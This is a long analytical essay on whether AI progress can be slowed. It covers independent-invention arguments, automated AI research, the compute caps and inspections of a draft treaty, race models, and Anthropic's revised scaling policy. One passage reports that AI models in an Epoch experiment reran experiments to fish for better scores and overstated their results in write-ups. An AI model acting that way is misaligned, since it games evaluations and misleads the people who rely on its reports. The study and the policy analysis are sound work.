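The best evidence for the third premise comes from the history of invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium with electricity. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany, who had not worked together, first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. The sociologist Robert K. Merton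 thought that such independent discoveries were "in principle the dominant pattern" and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, use these cases to argue that people discover technologies rather than choose them. They add that civilisations with no contact arrived at similar solutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency and tax officials. They compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley whatever barriers people put in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy and sells simulated tasks for training AI. Barnett had opposed most forms of pause in the 2023 forum debate.

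Their example from AI is GPT-4. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, that enough compute to train such a model became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained it two years later, which fits the idea that inventions come soon after the means to make them. But this is one case, and they estimate when enough chips existed in the world, not when one company had the money and desire to use them this way.

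Simultaneous discoveries show that removing one inventor often makes little difference, but they are much weaker evidence about removing most of them. Stopping both Bell and Gray, for example, would have delayed the telephone more than stopping either one alone. Suppose ten groups are independently looking for the same advance, and each would find it at a random time, after five years on average. The first discovery then comes after six months on average. If one group stops, the average wait rises to 6.7 months. If five stop, it doubles to a year, and if nine stop, it becomes five years. Restraint by a few groups therefore affects only "slightly when" the advance arrives, but restraint by nearly all of them can delay it by years.

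Probably only a few groups could make the next advance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without superior access to compute are likely to fall behind there. Their results are more favourable to the premise below the frontier, where many groups can soon repeat what only the leaders could do before. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years, and with small developers included it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

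How soon depends again on scale. Consider a group with a hundredth of the compute that today's best model needed.

| The group's compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to match today's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 4.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 1.8 years |
| Stays the same | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Stays the same | 1.5-fold, as at small scale | 11.4 years |

These times assume that methods would keep improving at the stated rate even if the leaders stopped, which is doubtful. Hall and Héroult worked separately, but followers in AI take many of their methods from the leaders, so a pause would leave them less to copy. They would still advance, but more slowly than their past record of catching up suggests.

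### Drago's reply

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, answered Mechanize's essay point by point. In *Technocalvinism*, he compares the belief that technology is beyond human control to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He too has a commercial interest, because Workshop Labs makes AI meant to assist people instead of replacing them.

Drago accepts that one technology makes another possible, and that several people may then see the opportunity at once, but argues that this doesn't determine which technologies people work on first. People can make a bigger shield without first making a bigger arrow. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport, though they built long roads. Greek craftsmen made a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and by Drago's account nobody made anything as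 complex again until the fourteenth century.

These examples refute the claim that people always invent and use a technology soon after they have the means. They are less helpful for AI, because they involve technologies that people neglected, and so don't show that people can hold back one they badly want. No Greek city was spending a fortune on geared computers or about to be overtaken by a neighbour.

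Drago's history of AI is more relevant. Google published the design of the transformer when it might have profited by keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its donors promised a billion dollars without expecting a return. Drago writes that most of OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed, but its release set off the investment boom. If any of these decisions had gone differently, today's compute might have arrived later. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That is hard to establish, since another company might have started the boom a few years later. Still, most supporters of a slowdown are asking for a delay of that length.

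Renewable energy is Drago's main example of deliberate steering. Solar and wind power could not compete with coal at first, so governments subsidized them until they were cheap enough to compete on their own. This is a good case for differential development, and it shows that policy can change which technology succeeds. But governments did this by speeding up an alternative, so it doesn't show that they could have slowed coal down without one, and nobody has yet built an AI that is as useful as a frontier model and much safer.

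Drago also calls Mechanize's position unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues begin by saying that technologies appear soon after they become possible. To account for technologies that societies have restrained, such as nuclear power, they narrow the claim to technologies that give quick, overwhelming advantages and have no good substitute. If people hold back a technology for a long time, supporters of the claim can always say its advantages weren't overwhelming. The objection is fair to the essay as written, but the narrower claim would be testable if its supporters listed in advance the technologies it covers, which would plausibly include AI.

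### "Eventually" and "soon"

In Mechanize's essay, Barnett and colleagues argue that people cannot give up a transformative technology altogether, though they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". They discuss human cloning, which nobody is known to have carried out, as a possible counterexample, but reply that it became feasible only a generation ago, which is too little time to tell.

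A generation is longer than almost any pause proposed for AI. Someone could agree with every historical claim in the essay and still support a 20-year halt. The essay opposes permanent relinquishment, which Bill Joy proposed in 2000. It doesn't show that a delay of two or ten years would fail, and it offers little argument for that.

Advanced AI will come eventually if people go on wanting it and no ban lasts forever. But only the claim that nobody can delay it bears on whether a slowdown is feasible, and that claim requires progress to continue at nearly the same speed whatever anyone does. The measurements count against this, since on most of the lower estimates of efficiency, stopping the growth of compute alone would remove more than half of the speed.

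The distinction also affects Drago's charge of inconsistency. Drago points out that Mechanize is hiring engineers to bring about something it calls inevitable, much as Marx wrote a pamphlet urging on a revolution that he thought history guaranteed. This isn't quite a contradiction, because Mechanize can believe that full automation is certain, that its date is not, and that sooner is better. But then it agrees with its opponents that people can change the date, and disagrees only about whether they should. The essay's last section argues for hurrying by citing medical cures and material abundance, but the claim of inevitability doesn't support that argument.

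### When AI does the research

Drago also objects that few researchers can advance the frontier, and cites a billion-dollar offer from Meta to one researcher, who turned it down. If talent is that scarce, chips and data don't produce progress by themselves. AI systems that do research could change this, because a company could then turn compute directly into research work. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

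Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether compute and a good model are enough to produce a new idea (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The researchers chose a recent training technique, invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then took two models that had never seen the paper on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and asked them to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

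Neither model came close to matching the human technique. Sol achieved 15 percent of the technique's improvement after Epoch allowed for Sol's slower training, or 35 percent on a generous reading, apparently by adapting known methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and one described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups overstated the quality and originality of their results, so a human would have had to check everything.

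Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't fully match it. This suggests that the models also had trouble carrying out an idea they didn't have to come up with themselves. Prime Intellect had AI agents without internet access compete to speed up a training run, and likewise found that none produced a fundamentally new method. It also found large differences between models at every stage, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results, so models may well get better at this quickly.

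Epoch's test covered a single technique, and 3,000 chip-hours cost only about $4,500 to $9,000 at the rental prices Denain and Wu give. Both companies have since released stronger models. The result is evidence that compute alone did not produce new ideas in the autumn of 2026. It doesn't show that AI contributes little to research when people supply the ideas.

AI's contribution to AI research at Anthropic already looks large. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of it. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses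 the tests, and falls to 1.4-fold with other companies' models included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, for reasons given in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Methods are only one part of progress, so for the overall pace to double while compute grows as usual, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and compute for testing ideas. If the two matter equally, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that two- to threefold speedup, or about 4-fold to 9-fold. Cotra's guess for the present is 10-fold, since each further improvement is harder to find than the last.

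The same reasoning shows why compute still matters. A tenfold increase in research work only doubled the speed, because experiments and training runs did not grow tenfold with it. AI researchers also run on chips, so a limit on all AI computing would restrict them as well as training and experiments. This makes compute a more powerful means of restraint than it was when all researchers were human.

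Automated research strengthens the first premise, because compute can now supply some of the work that used to require scarce researchers. But it weakens the third premise for now. The models that speed up research most are the newest ones inside a few companies, so other groups with plenty of chips can't yet make the same advances as quickly. That will change if strong models spread, as earlier ones did.

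The argument would become much stronger if AI research could sustain itself without any growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen. Better methods make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and the added effort produces better methods. The loop feeds itself if

return on research effort × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better methods on capability > 1.

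They take the return on research effort to be about 1, since methods and effort have both been growing about 3-fold a year. They measure capability with an index that combines many tests, and they put the effect of better methods on it at about 6.5. For progress to keep its pace without more people and chips, each one-point rise in the index would therefore have to make research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15 percent, more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9 percent. Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.59, which is below 1, so progress would gradually slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips, even with AI doing part of the work.

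The 9 percent relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, and it dates from September, before METR reported. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and thinks fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away. If the product passes 1, freezing the supply of chips would no longer ensure that progress slowed, and slowing it would require restricting how existing chips are used.

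## Limiting compute as a way to enforce a slowdown

The fourth premise of the organic growth argument is that no authority can bind everyone who could advance AI. This is more plausible for research than for computing power, because people can have ideas anywhere, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories. Most plans for enforcing a slowdown therefore start with the chips.

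### Why research is hard to police

A few people can work out a better training method with little equipment, at least until they need to test it at full scale. They would look like any other programmers to an inspector.

The same research also serves many purposes. Google's researchers tested the transformer mainly on translation when they introduced it in 2017, so an official looking for dangerous research would have had little reason to stop them. The survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's view that no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to draw one have failed.

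This is a problem for any plan in which officials judge projects one at a time. The American judge Richard Posner, for example, suggested a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. Another proposal in the survey is a treaty under which states would restrict a line of research once experts agreed it was worrying enough. Either plan could stop a project that openly aimed at superintelligence, but would probably miss a translation method that later turned out to matter.

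*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures, which impose constraints or incentives on AI developers, from intrinsic measures, which make developers want to build beneficial AI. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Baum worries that extrinsic measures could backfire by making researchers look for ways around them. The intrinsic measures he suggests include social norms, respected messengers, and a stigma on AI that isn't beneficial. He also suggests getting researchers to say publicly that they care about safety, because people who have said so feel uncomfortable when they ignore it.

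Norms can influence researchers whom inspectors never visit, but they work best on people who already mostly agree with them. In 2023, slightly more AI researchers wanted progress to speed up than to slow down, so a norm of going slowly would have had little chance. A law might still have changed what many of them did, since most people prefer work they can publish and be paid for.

Baum's worry also applies less to limits on chips than to bans on ideas. A researcher who resents a ban on an idea can keep thinking about it, but breaking a limit on chips still takes a lot of money and help from suppliers.

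### Early proposals to restrict hardware

Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, wanted to outlaw both AGI research and the production of more powerful hardware. He expected computers to match the human brain very soon, so he proposed making new processors weaker and destroying existing ones. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that hardware was a practical target because Moore's law depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which governments can easily regulate and nobody can build in secret.

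Berglas later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. They record his conclusion but not his reasons, so his change of mind is weak evidence by itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishing AGI because nobody had ever permanently given up such a general technology, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect it in future. They supported regulation but were unsure which kind would work best.

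Their verdict is about giving up AI permanently, whereas most current proposals are for a delay. The hardware has changed too. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, trained on two gaming graphics cards. Restricting AI hardware then would have meant restricting home computers, as Berglas proposed. Some writers in the survey thought AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy suspected instead that cutting-edge research would need investments large enough to detect, and they have been right so far about frontier models.

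### Finding a large training run

The most detailed plan for controlling compute is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It relies on the small number of companies that can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90 percent of the market for making their most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need.

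A government that could watch these companies would know about nearly every new AI chip, apart from those made by China's growing domestic industry. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Sales records show who bought them first, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China. (The H100 is a data-centre chip whose speed serves as a common unit of computing capacity.)

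A frontier developer then has to house its chips. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that needs its own electrical substation and large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images, and it gives off a lot of heat. Some factories, such as aluminium smelters, use as much power, so inspectors might have to visit them to check that they aren't being used to run AI chips.

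The largest sites also cost too much to build in secret. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Spending on this scale involves many suppliers, builders and technicians, any of whom might reveal the project.

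Smaller sites are harder to find. The table uses estimates from Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their peak speed in a fast, low-precision format.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily governments could find them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably quite easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Perhaps with great difficulty |
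| 16 | 2 years | With great difficulty |

A thousand chips use only 700 kilowatts, less than many factories, so governments would need sales records, inspections and informants to find them. Those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them more than three years. A cap on training compute is therefore much easier to enforce near the frontier than far below it.

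### What the draft agreement would require

Scher and colleagues set their compute cap far below the frontier. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to enforce it until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. The table gives their thresholds, with approximate costs from Denain and Wu's formula.

| Training run | Rule | Cost of the computation |
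|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over $2.2 million |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | Over $220,000 |
| Between 10²² FLOP and the ban | Needs approval and monitoring | From $22,000 |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Free | Under $22,000 |

The ban would start at a tenth of the compute threshold in the Sanders bill. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. They call their numbers guesses that need more study.

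A developer who wanted to train a model in the monitored range would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could halt it if the model showed worrying abilities. The same body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

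To keep anyone from training in secret, countries would have 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and even a broken chip would count until someone certified its destruction. The deadline looks optimistic, since the smallest of these groups would probably take until the second year, according to an appendix to the draft.

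Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so limiting connection speeds could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not verify how a site was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips that report on their own use could eventually replace many of the inspections, but secure versions may take two to five years to develop.

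A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, and the other would have five days to give one. If the coalition's executive council then ordered an inspection, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would still have their own intelligence services, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers.

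The penalties for a breach begin with sanctions. As a last resort, countries could attack the offending data centres with cyberweapons or military force. Whether any state would accept such terms depends more on rivalry between states than on chips.

These procedures could be too slow for an open breach. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run 100 times over the cap in about 12 days. Resident inspectors would notice much sooner, but someone would still have to stop the run. If governments destroyed the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning that comes with keeping the chips so that people can keep using the AI they have. The draft also allows limits on yearly chip production, which would reduce any compute overhang.

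### How a fixed cap erodes

A cap in FLOP limits how much computation goes into a model, but not what the model can do. As methods improve, developers can train more capable models under the same cap. If a system needs *R* times the permitted compute today and efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, it will fit under the cap after

ln *R* ÷ ln *g* years.

A system that needs 100 times the permitted compute would come within the limit after 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or after two years if it improves 10-fold a year.

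| Yearly gain in efficiency | System needs 10 times the cap | 100 times the cap | 10,000 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 22.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |

Scher and colleagues use the 3-fold figure. At that rate, a cap 100 times stricter at the start delays a system by only another 4.2 years. The formula also assumes steady progress, but a single invention can bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute a model needs by 7.2-fold, about 1.8 years of progress at 3-fold a year.

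A cap would probably slow this erosion somewhat, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large runs, and some of the biggest gains may appear only at large scale. Even so, a fixed cap is much better suited to a delay of a few years than of decades. It could give Amodei the extra year or two he wants if it started far enough below the compute needed for dangerous systems. To keep a cap effective for longer, governments would have to hold back better methods or keep lowering the cap.

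### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research, although they call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways to train AI outside the monitored sites, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. A research office would decide what to ban and what to allow under supervision. Countries could not let anyone fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as finding new drugs, could continue if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

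Scher and colleagues base enforcement on the small number of people who can advance the frontier. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

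One objection to a cap on compute is that a small group could still work in secret. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A cap would not stop such a group, so the plan offers the least protection against one of the surprises it is meant to prevent.

Restrictions on research would still be useful if people occasionally broke them. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain in efficiency from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, a system that now needs 100 times the compute cap would stay out of reach for 11.4 years instead of 4.2. This delay is the best argument for restricting research, but nobody knows whether a ban would slow efficiency gains that much.

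The conflict with safety research is harder to resolve. Training on human feedback, for example, made models more truthful, but it also made them more useful for their size, so a ban on methods that greatly reduce the compute a model needs might well have covered it. The research office could allow such work under supervision, but its officials would face the same problem as anyone who tries to favour safety over capabilities. If they made a mistake, they could hold up the alignment research that the delay is meant to allow.

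Another objection is that such limits threaten freedom, because an agency that tracks researchers and decides what they may publish could abuse its powers. The United States already treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped a case in 1979 that might have decided it. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people, including many whose work has little to do with superintelligence.

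Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is a greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might gain more power than anyone has ever had. They also suggest narrow powers and shared international control to prevent abuse. Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is likely soon. For someone who doubts that, the proposal would mean accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

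Finally, Baum's worry applies fully to the ban. Many researchers would see it as an attack on their profession, but the agency would need their help to understand new ideas and hear about violations.

### What a falling cap would cost

The alternative is to leave research unrestricted and lower the cap as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, the limits have to fall by two-thirds every year to rule out the same systems. The table applies this rate to the draft's main cap and to the largest group of chips that people could keep unregistered.

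| Years after the start | Cap on training | Largest unregistered group, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2 |

Hardly any individual owns 16 H100s, so the initial limit would mostly affect companies and universities. By the third year, anyone with a single H100 would have to register it. A gaming computer a fifth as fast as an H100 would reach the limit in the fourth year. Its owner might then have to accept monitoring, buy a weaker machine, or do demanding work in an approved data centre. Such restrictions are close to what Berglas originally proposed.

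Scher and colleagues use this problem to argue for limits on research. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". The objections to policing research therefore have to be weighed against those to monitoring consumer computers. A fixed cap without research limits avoids both kinds of intrusion, but works for only a few years.

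Ordinary users would also miss out on better models. The best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. They arrive so quickly because companies train them in data centres and home computers only have to run them. A cap would cut off the supply of stronger models, though people could keep the copies they already had.

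Existing chatbots would also stay available, but they would gradually become outdated. Under the draft, a company could not train a replacement for a model that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and any further training of the existing model would have to stay under 10²³ FLOP. That much training may be enough to correct faults and add some recent knowledge, but perhaps not to keep a model useful for decades.

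### Where compute is a poor measure

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability, and a specialised model may be harmless at a level of compute that would be worrying for a general one. A single compute limit will therefore stop some safe projects and allow some risky ones. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Inspectors can, however, measure compute in advance.

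A cap on training also does not limit gains from using more compute to run a model. Scher and colleagues recognised this in 2025 as an early sign that their plan might become less effective.

Running a model is also getting cheaper very quickly, though estimates of the speed vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving problems falls about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and about 25-fold on another, and that the price of using models at a fixed level of performance falls 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

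The same budget buys far more AI work each year, so prices matter for any limit on the use of models, but they are a poor guide to how fast a cap on training loses its effect.

The draft mostly avoids limiting how people use models. It says that existing models, as of August 2025, were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research. It warns that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has reached this point or is close to it.

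An inspector would then have to tell whether a model was being used to improve AI or to write ordinary software. That is much harder than checking whether a large training run is under way, and it could expose the private work of millions of customers. Scher and colleagues expected such monitoring to become more expensive, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited. A government could avoid the monitoring by shutting down the most capable models, but people would lose services they already use.

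## Rival companies and rival states

Even if inspectors could find every large training run, companies and governments would still have to agree to inspections. They have a reason to refuse, because whoever slows down alone expects a rival to overtake it. The rival then builds the same dangerous systems a little later, and the developer that cared enough to slow down has less influence over how they turn out.

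The strength of this objection depends on how quickly the rival would catch up and how bad it would be to come second. The objection also doesn't rule out an agreement to slow down together.

### Why racing teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. The team then chooses its level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

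A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, *d*, raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it now causes a disaster slightly more often, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

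*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the result is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, both teams choose 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. Both would be better off if they both took full precautions, but neither gains by doing so alone.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks, while strong ones can be careful. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. In both cases the most capable team wins. The table applies the formulas to *μ* = 2, where the gap between the best and worst possible teams counts twice as much as all the precautions a team could take.

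| Enmity | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more information both usually raise the danger here, but extra teams can lower it if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble on cutting corners.

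The result about information is a problem for anyone who wants outside evaluators to report on the companies' progress. When METR announced that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, rivals learned how hard they would have to work to keep up. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and real companies can hardly agree to slow down without knowing what the others are doing. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and they would rather reduce enmity between teams and encourage them to merge.

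The model also has a single finish line, while AI companies have competed through many releases and could learn from each one. The model explains why careful people might cut corners, but its percentages are not estimates of the actual risk.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards as the company's models became more capable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

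Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

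Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition in its announcement. It said it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they were dangerous. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. The federal government had done little about safety, and some of the safeguards planned for later models were probably impossible without outside help.

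Version 3.0 still included some promises to delay, but they depended on what competitors did.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
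| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation people worry about most. The promise to delay while in the lead resembles the race model with full information, in which a team is only as careful as its lead allows. The bar for "highly capable" was also very high, since a model had to be able to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, leading research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

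Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version set strict rules but let Anthropic relax them in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now starts with looser rules, which it will tighten if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

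Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than keeping a promise Anthropic wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also argue that a company that blames competition should campaign harder for regulation, as Amodei has since done.

The episode is good evidence that a company that takes the risks seriously may not be willing to stop alone. But companies can still slow down somewhat on their own. Nine months later, Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI withheld a nearly finished model. These delays were short, roughly as long as a company with a lead of a few months can wait without losing it.

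The old policy also had some influence on rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. That doesn't fit a simple race to the bottom, though a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by pausing.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

It is natural to assume that a country with a six-month lead can stop for six months before a rival catches up. Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that it can stop for longer, because followers learn from the leader. The follower's speed in Gan's model is

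own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term is diffusion. In a simple version where the follower's own research has a constant speed, let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. The time the follower needs to catch up, divided by the original lead, is then

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

If diffusion provides four fifths of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and the ratio is about 2. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up. It advances quickly at first, but as the gap closes it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

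Gan calculates that the share that comes from diffusion is 81 percent, working backwards from the AI Futures Project's figures for the lead (six months) and the catch-up time (12 months). Nobody measured the share itself. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in six months.

In Gan's scenario, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race and 29 percent if the leader pauses for those 12 months while continuing its safety research. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If the follower's project stays dangerous until it also finishes, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The case for a unilateral pause therefore depends heavily on what the first country to finish could do about the other's project.

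Some milder restraints do worse than a pause. Gan tests one rule that makes researchers use AI models that are some months old, much like the waiting period Amodei proposes. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 to 68 percent, but if the follower keeps racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent. It slows the leader most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and build dangerous systems of its own. This is a reason to bind both countries or to slow down earlier.

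### When a mutual pause stops holding

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, but each could cheat by continuing its research in secret. Gan treats this as a game with the following payoffs for each country.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

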